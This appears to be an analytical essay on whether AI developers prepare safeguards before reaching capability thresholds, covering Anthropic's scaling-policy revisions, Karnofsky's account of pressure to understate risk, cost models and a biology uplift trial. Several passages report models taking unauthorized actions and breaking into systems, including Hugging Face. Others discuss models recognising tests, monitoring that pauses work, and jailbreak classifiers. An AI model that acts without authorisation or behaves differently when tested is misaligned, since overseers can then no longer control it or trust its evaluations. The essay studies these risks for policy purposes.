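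Security controls can also raise false alarms, and these can be more disruptive than a misdirected customer request. OpenAI's new internal monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model and to pause the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, so a false alarm could stop an experiment.

Anthropic also stopped some tests while it tightened its controls after the breakouts it disclosed in July. It suspended outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These delays came from adding the controls rather than from running them, because a company that already had the controls would have had less reason to stop.

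### Which safeguards become cheap enough?

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing to run a model. A guard like Anthropic's 2025 system, at 23.7 percent, would add almost $20 million a month, or $474 million over the 24 months in the earlier example. That is far more than the $100 million cost of avoiding the threshold. A guard like the 2026 system, at 1 percent, would add about $20 million over the same 24 months. With everything else already prepared, the cheaper classifier alone would make an honest declaration the better choice.

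Lost customers could reverse this. If the model brings in $3 billion a year and the guard costs the developer 1 percent of that revenue in lost customers, the developer loses another $60 million over two years, and its total of $80 million is still below the cost of avoidance. If the guard costs it 2 percent, the total is $140 million, and the developer saves money by denying that the model has reached the threshold. Once the computing is this cheap, the developer's estimate of how many customers will leave matters more than any further savings on classifiers.

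A narrow filter on a model that the developer hosts can therefore cost very little to run, and so can a written risk report. A broad filter for cybersecurity or advanced biology probably can't at first, though Anthropic's 85 percent reduction shows that the cost can fall quickly after launch. The first few months, when the developer has to decide whether to declare, may be the most expensive.

Security is unlikely to become cheap in the same way. Assuming for illustration that each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year, together they cost $75 million a year. That excludes the product work they would otherwise have done and the time that new rules take from everyone else. The computing cost of a filter rises with the model's use, so the developer can pay for it out of sales. But the developer has to pay for security while the model is still in training, before it knows whether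 the model will earn anything.

But the formula includes only the costs that a declaration adds. A company can't easily switch strong security on and off for each model, so once that security is in place, the next model that needs the same protection adds very little cost, as with Anthropic's entry-level threshold for AI research. A developer whose staff already work under the rules saves nothing by denying that another model has reached the threshold, unless it hopes to relax the rules.

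## What happens when the required safeguard cannot be ready in time?

Early preparation helps by removing the wait for a safeguard, but sometimes a developer can't remove it, because the safeguard takes too long to build or nobody knows how to build it. Suppose the safeguard in the earlier example takes five years instead of nine months, and the developer expects to reach the threshold in two. If it starts today, it will still have to wait three years, at a cost of $3.6 billion. Starting today instead of at the threshold saves $2.4 billion, but the developer could avoid the remaining $3.6 billion by denying that the model has reached the threshold, which costs $100 million. A developer that plans to do this has no financial reason to work on the safeguard at all.

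Anthropic came close to being unable to prepare the safeguards above ASL-3 in time. In February 2026, on the day the company published version 3.0 of its policy, Karnofsky described what this was like.

### What the next tier demanded

Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4. In 2023 it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher tiers mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable. It also expected some of the later protections to be difficult or impossible for one company to provide, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

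According to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic still generally understood that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps also stop those programmes from jailbreaking its models, once a model could help expert teams create novel weapons or could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years.

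On RAND's scale, this means at least SL4. Nevo and colleagues defined the top levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. At SL4, the attacker is a leading state running an ordinary operation, with roughly 100 skilled people, a year and up to $10 million. At SL5, the same state treats the theft as a top priority and spends years on it, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. States can also do things that criminals mostly can't, such as intercepting communications and giving their spies legal cover.

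RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted that judgement in 2026 when explaining why it was rewriting its policy. Karnofsky wrote that if the best-resourced states made a company's weights a top target, the measures needed to stop them would be extreme. He didn't think a company could adopt them in the near term and still develop AI quickly.

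Selling access to a model makes it harder to secure. A government can run a copy on an isolated classified network, but the copies that serve paying customers run in data centres connected to the internet, and a thief needs only one copy. Isolating all of them would end most of the business. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of reaching unprecedented levels of security, which suggests that in 2026 the company was still looking for a method.

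A model that could dramatically speed up AI research needs more than good security, because the model itself might be the danger. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's current recommendation that developers of such models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Karnofsky gave several reasons why no company could promise to have one ready. Researchers are very unsure how large the risk from misaligned AI is or how to reduce it. Some of the problems may appear only in highly advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand. Much of the research is exploratory and may fail. He thought researchers had a real chance of coming to understand the risk very well, perhaps with help from AI, but also a real chance of being left with an educated guess.

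Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how such an argument looks today. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and tests of how they behave. It judges that each of these shows hidden misalignment to be "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when researchers are testing it could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its case.

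That argument concerns models that Anthropic already has. A developer that wants to prepare early would need to make the same argument for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky noticed that preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the work on ASL-3. The goals were "daunting and abstract". He thought the company could either try long shots that might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve its security gradually and hope that an industry-wide regulatory pause or slower AI progress would keep the requirements from applying soon.

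He also thought the policy was distorting how the company assessed risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have done the company extreme damage, because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. He expected the public to gain little from that. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. An unprepared company can therefore underestimate its model's capabilities and overestimate its planned safeguards.

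Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished the company weren't in that position.

His account is the best available evidence that developers feel this temptation, since companies rarely admit to it. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025 and the pressure was one of his main reasons for it. Still, his account reflects poorly on his own employer, since it says the company had strong reasons to misjudge its models.

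His statement that the company made no unreasonable calls is harder to accept, because people under pressure are poorly placed to notice whether it has affected them. Outsiders can examine the case of Claude Opus 4.6 most closely. Anthropic placed the model below a research threshold partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff, even though crossing that threshold would have required little that the company hadn't already prepared. If the evidence was this thin when so little more was required, it is worrying how the company would have handled a threshold that required much more.

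### Why ASL-3 went better

| | ASL-3 | ASL-4 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Detailed from 2023 | Largely blank |
| Main attackers | Non-experts and criminal groups | State-backed programmes |
| A known way to meet it | Classifiers and ordinary security controls | None within the expected two years |
| If the company wasn't ready | Stopgaps, or a delay while it finished | A pause, potentially of years |
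| The work, as Karnofsky described it | Urgent and focused | Long shots or gradual improvement |

Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He compared it to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he tried to beat his own record rather than the world record. The standards for the higher tiers had come from an abstract view of what would make the risk low, and nobody had checked whether a company could meet them. Setting achievable goals is a sensible way to motivate a company, but a model is no less dangerous because its developer can't meet a stricter standard.

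Both tiers came under the same company's policy, but they differed in several ways besides whether the safeguard was feasible, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

Employees can't prepare for a standard that nobody has written down, and Anthropic had dropped its early promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company therefore caused some of the vagueness that Karnofsky complained about. Employees may also have had less reason to hurry if they knew the policy might change. Karnofsky began arguing for the change three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the campaign to remove the higher requirements overlapped with the period when the company should have been preparing for them.

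The kind of safeguard may matter more than the tier. The classifiers were the clear success at ASL-3. Security went less smoothly, and Anthropic narrowed its wording on insiders eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. ASL-4 was mostly about security, so it would probably have been harder for the company even at the same level of ambition. Competition and politics had also changed. Anthropic adopted its first policy when governments seemed close to regulating AI, but by 2026 the US government cared more about competitiveness.

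The comparison fits the argument for early preparation. When Anthropic could finish a safeguard, it prepared, and it acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. When it couldn't see how to finish one, preparation slowed and staff felt pressure to conclude that the threshold was still far away. But these are only two cases from one company, and the difference in incentives isn't the only possible explanation.

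### What an unprepared developer can do

The simplest option is to pause, as the early policies promised. Karnofsky thought this would be a mistake for a single company in 2026. He believed some developers not far behind would take advantage of a pause. He also expected a long period in which a company could no longer show its models were safe but couldn't convince anyone else they were dangerous. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

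Williams and Freund saw more value in a pause. They thought it would be a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and that it might have prompted others to act together. Whether others would have done so depends on what evidence the company can show. Karnofsky agreed that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances and said he had a private document describing them. Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company's policy, asked him to publish it. Publishing it would be useful because a company is easier to hold to account if it has said in advance when it would stop.

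A developer can also invoke an escape clause. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

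This clause suits a company that is behind. The first developer to reach a threshold can't honestly argue that somebody else has already created the danger, though it could argue that somebody is about to. It would also have to judge a rival's unreleased models and private security, and it may know very little about either. Karnofsky also objected to the clause because he expected that if Anthropic invoked it, nobody would be alarmed, and other companies would learn that they could discard their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

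A company can also define the required safeguard loosely enough that it already meets the standard or soon will. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have written ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, and said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Of all the options, this is probably the hardest for outsiders to notice, especially when the company never published an earlier definition to compare with the new one.

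A developer that doesn't want to weaken the standard can keep it as a recommendation but drop its promise to meet it unilaterally, as Anthropic did. Everyone can then see the gap between what the company recommends and what it does.

The remaining options limit who can use the model. A release to a small number of known customers makes misuse less likely and brings in some money. If it earned 40 percent as much as a full release, the three-year wait in the example would cost about $2.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion, which is still far more than the cost of avoidance. A limited release can also improve security if the company keeps the weights in fewer places. Karnofsky mentioned that serious protection against states might require releasing models only in very limited settings, and thought this would slow the company about as much as a pause.

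A developer can keep the model internal, giving up sales but still using the model for its own research, so it loses less ground to rivals than it would by pausing. This works reasonably well if the danger comes from malicious customers, but much less well if the danger is theft, because the weights still exist, or the model's own behavior. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. Outsiders also know very little about a model they can't use.

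None of these options makes the safeguard ready, but some reduce the danger in the meantime, while others only reduce the burden on the developer. A pause does the most for safety within the company that pauses, and dropping the promise burdens the developer least. An honest declaration is easiest for the companies that have given up the most.

### Anthropic's choice in version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy: test results were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, the US government had little interest in regulation, and the company couldn't meet the higher requirements alone. It said it had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that the strong protections it had envisioned for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

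Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if its competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. SL4 has moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. These changes weaken the company's promises about the future but don't remove any existing protection, since ASL-3 protections stay in place.

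Anthropic accepted some new obligations in return. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that addresses the gap between its current safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. The reports also cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. If the company decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

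Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and has the same basic structure. In version 3.1, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic says it also updated its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between two of its Risk Reports. These thresholds have become easier to change because neither now obliges the company to stop.

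Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but grew more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards used to mean breaking a public promise, which would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps from regulators too. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies the release won't cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

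They argued in favour of the change, saying that being open about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company won't honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer provided in the same structured way, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

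They also made a point that is hard to answer. If only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic itself reasons, the company should push harder for strong regulation than it seemed to be doing.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He also quoted a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rejected a critic's claim that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, replying that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that they would one day force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reported in spring 2026 that the market stood at about zero.

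These critics think a commitment matters only when it is hard to keep, so outsiders should never have relied on a promise that a company can rewrite just before that point. Some of them had expected Anthropic to change its promise. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who remembered employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later that he could rely on the scaling policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said he had never believed in the policy.

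Habryka called Anthropic's old policy obviously unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he said the company should still be accountable for having broken its word. Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change in advance was far better than quietly breaking the promise at the next release.

Habryka also thought the promise had done some harm while it lasted. He had long thought protection against state hackers was unachievable and had said so to people at Anthropic, but many of them told him they were aiming for it. Meanwhile, he met people who thought the US had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If he is right, some people planned around a safeguard that nobody knew how to build.

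Another critic compared the change to a nuclear power deciding not to retaliate after an attack because retaliation would no longer do any good. The threat of retaliation is supposed to prevent the attack. On this view, a credible promise to pause might have changed how other companies behaved, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

Karnofsky rejected the premise that every developer would prefer to slow down if the others did, so he saw no agreement for a credible promise to bring about. He said the policy had always allowed revisions. He had meant such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and help people agree on the risks, not to produce a voluntary pause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment, and that he was significantly responsible for the revision. He preferred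 to revise the policy early because waiting until the last possible moment would have set a worse example for other companies, and he thought that moment could be quite soon.

He also doubted that strict promises achieve much with a company that doesn't care about safety, since it would just abandon them when they became burdensome. An Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity similarly argued that companies that do care would pause only when they thought it a good idea anyway. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be.

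The critics are right that the old wording claimed more than the company would deliver, and Karnofsky partly agrees. The argument about early preparation depends mainly on whether the people who had to prepare believed the threat of a pause. The threat seems to have been credible enough to get the ASL-3 safeguards finished, but too drastic to be useful after that. Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked mostly because it publicly declared a goal that leaders supported, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews would still motivate people without the threat of a pause.

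The episode also suggests, as other developers will have noticed, that dropping a promise harms a company less than one might expect. Anthropic lost the trust of some of its closest observers, but nine months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

### Holding models back in 2026

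Anthropic then slowed down several times, though no promise required it to. It had already argued in June that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and said it would help build the systems for a credible pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day before Anthropic made that argument, OpenAI had argued that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules.

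Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after that summer's breakouts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios, the staff it moved to security work had to meet set criteria before they could return to their old jobs. This was a small if-then commitment that the company made internally, after the breakouts had already happened.

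Restricted release became common too. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Only a few users had access during that time. In September, OpenAI similarly restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities.

In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model and paused general releases. Ortutay reported that training would move from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

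This partly supports Karnofsky, since Anthropic accepted a costly delay nine months after dropping its promise to do so. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and alone decides whether the result is good enough. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, but Karnofsky thought that meeting the old ASL-4 requirements might take a pause of years. In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended and importantly costly pause. It is debatable whether six weeks qualifies.

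A delay may also cost a company less than it seems to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and one day's price movement doesn't show that the delay did no financial harm. Still, the rise suggests that investors don't always punish a company for waiting, at least when the wait is short and the company gives safety as the reason.

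## Can making a threshold cheap to reach do harm?

A delay that hurts a developer can benefit others, because while a finished model waits for safeguards, researchers can study it and governments have longer to react. Preparing safeguards early removes that delay, so it could do harm even if it makes the developer more honest. The developer might scale faster, stop asking how dangerous its models are, lower its standard to match the safeguards it has built, or build the wrong safeguards.

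### Spending safety on speed

Making an activity safer can lead people to take more risk, an effect known as risk compensation. Drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, though the belts still save lives overall. Competition can make the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of AI competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each company chooses how much risk to accept, and a company that accepts more gets a more capable system, as long as no disaster happens. When researchers find a way to make systems safer, a company can keep the same performance at lower risk, or it can build a more powerful system to beat its rivals, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

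Here is a made-up example with one developer and two models. The weaker model earns $10 billion and has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The stronger one earns $16 billion. A disaster wipes out the earnings and costs the developer another $40 billion. The weaker model is therefore worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40, or $9 billion. The stronger model's value depends on how safe researchers can make it.

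| Chance of disaster with the stronger model | Its value to the developer ($ billion) | Model released | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.8 | Weaker | 2% |
| 12% | 9.3 | Stronger | 12% |
| 5% | 13.2 | Stronger | 5% |
| 1% | 15.4 | Stronger | 1% |

The developer switches to the stronger model once its risk falls below 12.5 percent. Until that risk falls below 2 percent, the public faces more danger than if nobody had done the safety research. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this range the "dangerous valley". A system in the valley is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it, but society doesn't yet benefit.

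The result depends on how careful the developer already was. If a disaster would cost it only $4 billion, it would release the stronger model even at a 30 percent risk, and any further safety improvement would reduce the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar condition for rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the rivals aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces total risk by less than one would expect, or even raises it.

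The example makes it look easy for risk to rise because the developer has only two models to choose from. In the model for companies, Modeling Cooperation reports, total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. More plausibly, competition cancels some or all of the gain.

These models leave out if-then commitments, which could keep a developer out of the valley. Suppose the developer has promised not to release the stronger model until its risk is 2 percent or lower. Then a safeguard that reduces the risk to 10 percent doesn't permit a release, however cheap it is. Risk compensation is mostly a problem when the required safeguards are too weak for the danger, and a developer can start early on strong safeguards as well as weak ones.

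Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own fixed speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms do better by jointly keeping pace with safety than by racing whenever

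λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ summarises the rate of disaster the two firms would face by racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both race. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, restraint is worthwhile when λ is at least 10 percent a year. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, λ need only be 2 percent.

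When safety research is faster, firms that hold back to keep pace with it give up less growth, because they can develop more powerful systems sooner without getting ahead of safety. But each firm may still race if it expects the other to, and Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research doesn't rule this out. Cooperation is also harder when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

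An unprepared developer could also become more reckless because it has to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simulated race led people to choose unsafe development over safe development. A game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a developer stuck behind its rivals for nine months may not use that time to become more careful.

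Safeguard work might speed up AI more directly. Guest and colleagues were writing about alignment, the work of making systems behave as their developers intend, which often makes the systems more useful too. For example, training GPT-4 on human feedback made it more useful, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it. That would leave OpenAI with more money for the next model. Guest and colleagues thought accidental discoveries about how to build more capable systems might matter less, because so many people are already looking for them.

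A classifier guard lets a company sell a model it would otherwise have held back, though it doesn't make the model smarter. In the earlier example, having the safeguard ready saved the developer $900 million in delay costs, which it could spend on training. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, describes a theoretical model in which more resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the danger depending on the size of the market.

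Early preparation can therefore do harm when the developer would otherwise have waited and its safeguards don't cover the main danger. For example, a classifier for biological weapons might let a company release a model months sooner when the larger risk is that the model will sabotage research. A developer that would have denied reaching the threshold wouldn't have waited anyway, so early preparation doesn't shorten its delay.

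### Switching on protections without finding out

A company that has its safeguards on can release a model without knowing whether they were necessary. This is convenient for the company, but other people may need that information.

Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other developers and governments to act. When a model reached an important one, the company planned to protect its own model and present the evidence to them. This mostly hadn't happened by the time Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy. The announcement explained that while its models were in the "zone of ambiguity", the company could justify precautions for itself but had only a weak case for asking anyone else to take them.

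Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but with enough evidence to win support for global action. Having safeguards ready doesn't cause this ambiguity, but it makes the ambiguity easier to tolerate.

The best attempt to resolve it so far is a randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.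 They worked alone, without protocols or teaching, on harmless tasks that used the skills needed to make a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. The researchers published the percentages in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
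|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five without it. People with AI got further through almost every step, though, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

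So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had planned for 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the other group to succeed. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for mid-2025 models, but they could have helped substantially or not at all.

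This may be the trial that Karnofsky described as forthcoming, although the paper is dated six days before he wrote that. Either way, it fits Anthropic's complaint that such studies are so slow that stronger models come out before they end.

Other evidence points to larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on hands-on skill and so create a false sense of security.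 A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

Even an inconclusive trial can be useful. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Anthropic would need these people's agreement if it wanted others to act.

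Safeguards that are cheap to run make an honest declaration affordable, but they also give a company less reason of its own to pay for this knowledge. The trial cost $1.9 million. In the earlier example, running the safeguard for 24 months costs $48 million, so a trial is worth buying if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of showing that the company can switch the safeguard off. If the safeguard cost only $1.5 million to run, the trial would never be worth the price to the company.

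Outsiders also learn less from a declaration that costs the company little. If a company accepted a loss of $1 billion to declare that its model had reached a threshold, people would assume it had strong evidence. If it only has to switch on a finished classifier, it may declare this only because it couldn't rule the danger out.

Precaution didn't prevent the trial. It began about a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for it. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew the opposite lesson from the objection. He wanted safeguards built and tested first, and large trials run perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests could be trusted. He noted that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and that four new frontier models came out while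 the trial was running. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so he argued that companies that wait for a trial to show they need a safeguard will have to build it in a hurry.

Righetti limited this plan to releases that a company can largely reverse, such as a hosted model whose safeguards it can tighten later. A company can't do that with published weights. He also thought the main shortage was of skilled people to run trials, since setting up this one took four people more than a year. Industry could pool the cost, or government institutes could do the work, so the research need not depend on one company wanting the answer. The objection is a good reason to keep testing after the safeguards are on, but it doesn't justify leaving them unbuilt.

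### When the standard shrinks to fit

Having a partly built safeguard reduces what a company would save by lowering the standard, but makes lowering it much easier to justify. In the earlier example, a company three months from finishing a safeguard saves $320 million if it decides that what it already has is good enough. A developer that hasn't started would save three times as much by lowering the standard, but it has nothing it could plausibly describe as adequate.

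Two cases fit this pattern, though both have innocent explanations. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, when its security work was well advanced. OpenAI published its narrow reading of the rule on internal safeguards the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, when its customer safeguards were ready but its internal ones were not.

Drift can also happen even if the wording stays the same. Karnofsky warned that people who have to carry out a safety measure they think is unreasonable may focus on complying with it literally and lose sight of its purpose. A finished safeguard can have a similar effect, because staff start to treat having it as the goal. Guest and colleagues worried that decision-makers might see that one danger is under control and overlook the others, or assume that a method that works on today's systems will work on later ones.

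The contractor chats that Anthropic left unfiltered show that a safeguard can exist and still fail. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms involved, according to The Next Web, though vendors had vetted them.

Governments could turn a ready safeguard into a legal minimum. Karnofsky observed that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. This could be one of the best effects of early preparation, because careless developers would have to match the careful one. But officials might also settle for whatever the leading company finds convenient. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds a system and a specialist company that adapts it. In this model, weak safety rules can make the final product less safe than no rules would. The situation differs from a capability threshold,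 but it is a reason not to assume that any minimum is better than none.

Publishing what a safeguard does makes it harder to weaken quietly. Karnofsky said that after Anthropic released its report on the ASL-3 protections, staff discussing exemptions or changes to the classifiers often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update. This slowed, but did not forbid, changes that would increase risk. It works only if the report is specific. If a company has published an estimate of how often a working jailbreak will be available, it can't easily let that number double unnoticed, whereas almost any change would be consistent with a promise to be "robust".

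It also helps to write the standard before building the safeguard, and to base that standard on the danger. In the example with two models, the promise to stay at or below 2 percent is useful because the developer made it before knowing that its safeguard would reach only 10 percent. An unprepared company would also be tempted to relax its standard, and would save more by doing so. Letting a company decide alone that its own safeguard is sufficient is dangerous, however early the company started.

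### Preparing for the wrong danger

A company can be honest, meet its own standard on time, and still use its effort poorly. Karnofsky, for example, worries that Anthropic focused on preventing the theft of model weights and gave too little attention to ordinary security work.

Similarly, he wasn't sure that making models very hard to jailbreak on a few subjects, as Anthropic did, was better than making them somewhat harder to jailbreak on many. The employees who do this work are also often those who care most about safety, so a rule that keeps them busy with one protection can take them away from something they think is more urgent.

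The laboratory trial gives some support to this worry. Anthropic aimed its first classifiers at people without expertise, but mid-2025 models seem to have given such people only modest help in the laboratory, and experts may have been able to do more with them. In September 2026, the Florida radio station WDBO reported on Anthropic's account of how people had misused its models. The misuse included research that could lead to better vaccines but could also make a pathogen more dangerous. Only one case, a covert attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic said it had directed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

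That doesn't show the early classifiers were a mistake. Anthropic had no such trial to consult when it started building them, and the results still allow for a substantial effect. Anthropic could also retrain the classifiers when its worries changed in 2026. Karnofsky thought some of the skills the company developed would be useful against other kinds of misuse, and that even the limits on outbound data were a reasonable bet.

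Of the four objections, this one counts most directly against preparing early, because a company that starts sooner knows less about what it will need. Unlike broad security measures, a narrow safeguard for a distant threshold is a gamble, particularly if building it takes people away from fixing a problem the company already has.

Righetti's post suggests one way to limit this risk, since he treats the decision to start developing a safeguard as separate from the decision about when it must work reliably. A company can design several safeguards and build rough versions while it is still unsure which danger will come first, then spend most of the money on the ones its tests support. This works only if it keeps testing, because a company that stops investigating once its first safeguard is on won't find out if it protected against the wrong people.

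## What gets a developer to prepare before it must?

Building even rough versions of several safeguards costs money that no rule yet requires a developer to spend. In the earlier made-up example, a company gained by building a $60 million safeguard early only if avoiding the threshold would cost it more than $168 million. When avoiding the threshold cost $100 million, the company did nothing to prepare.

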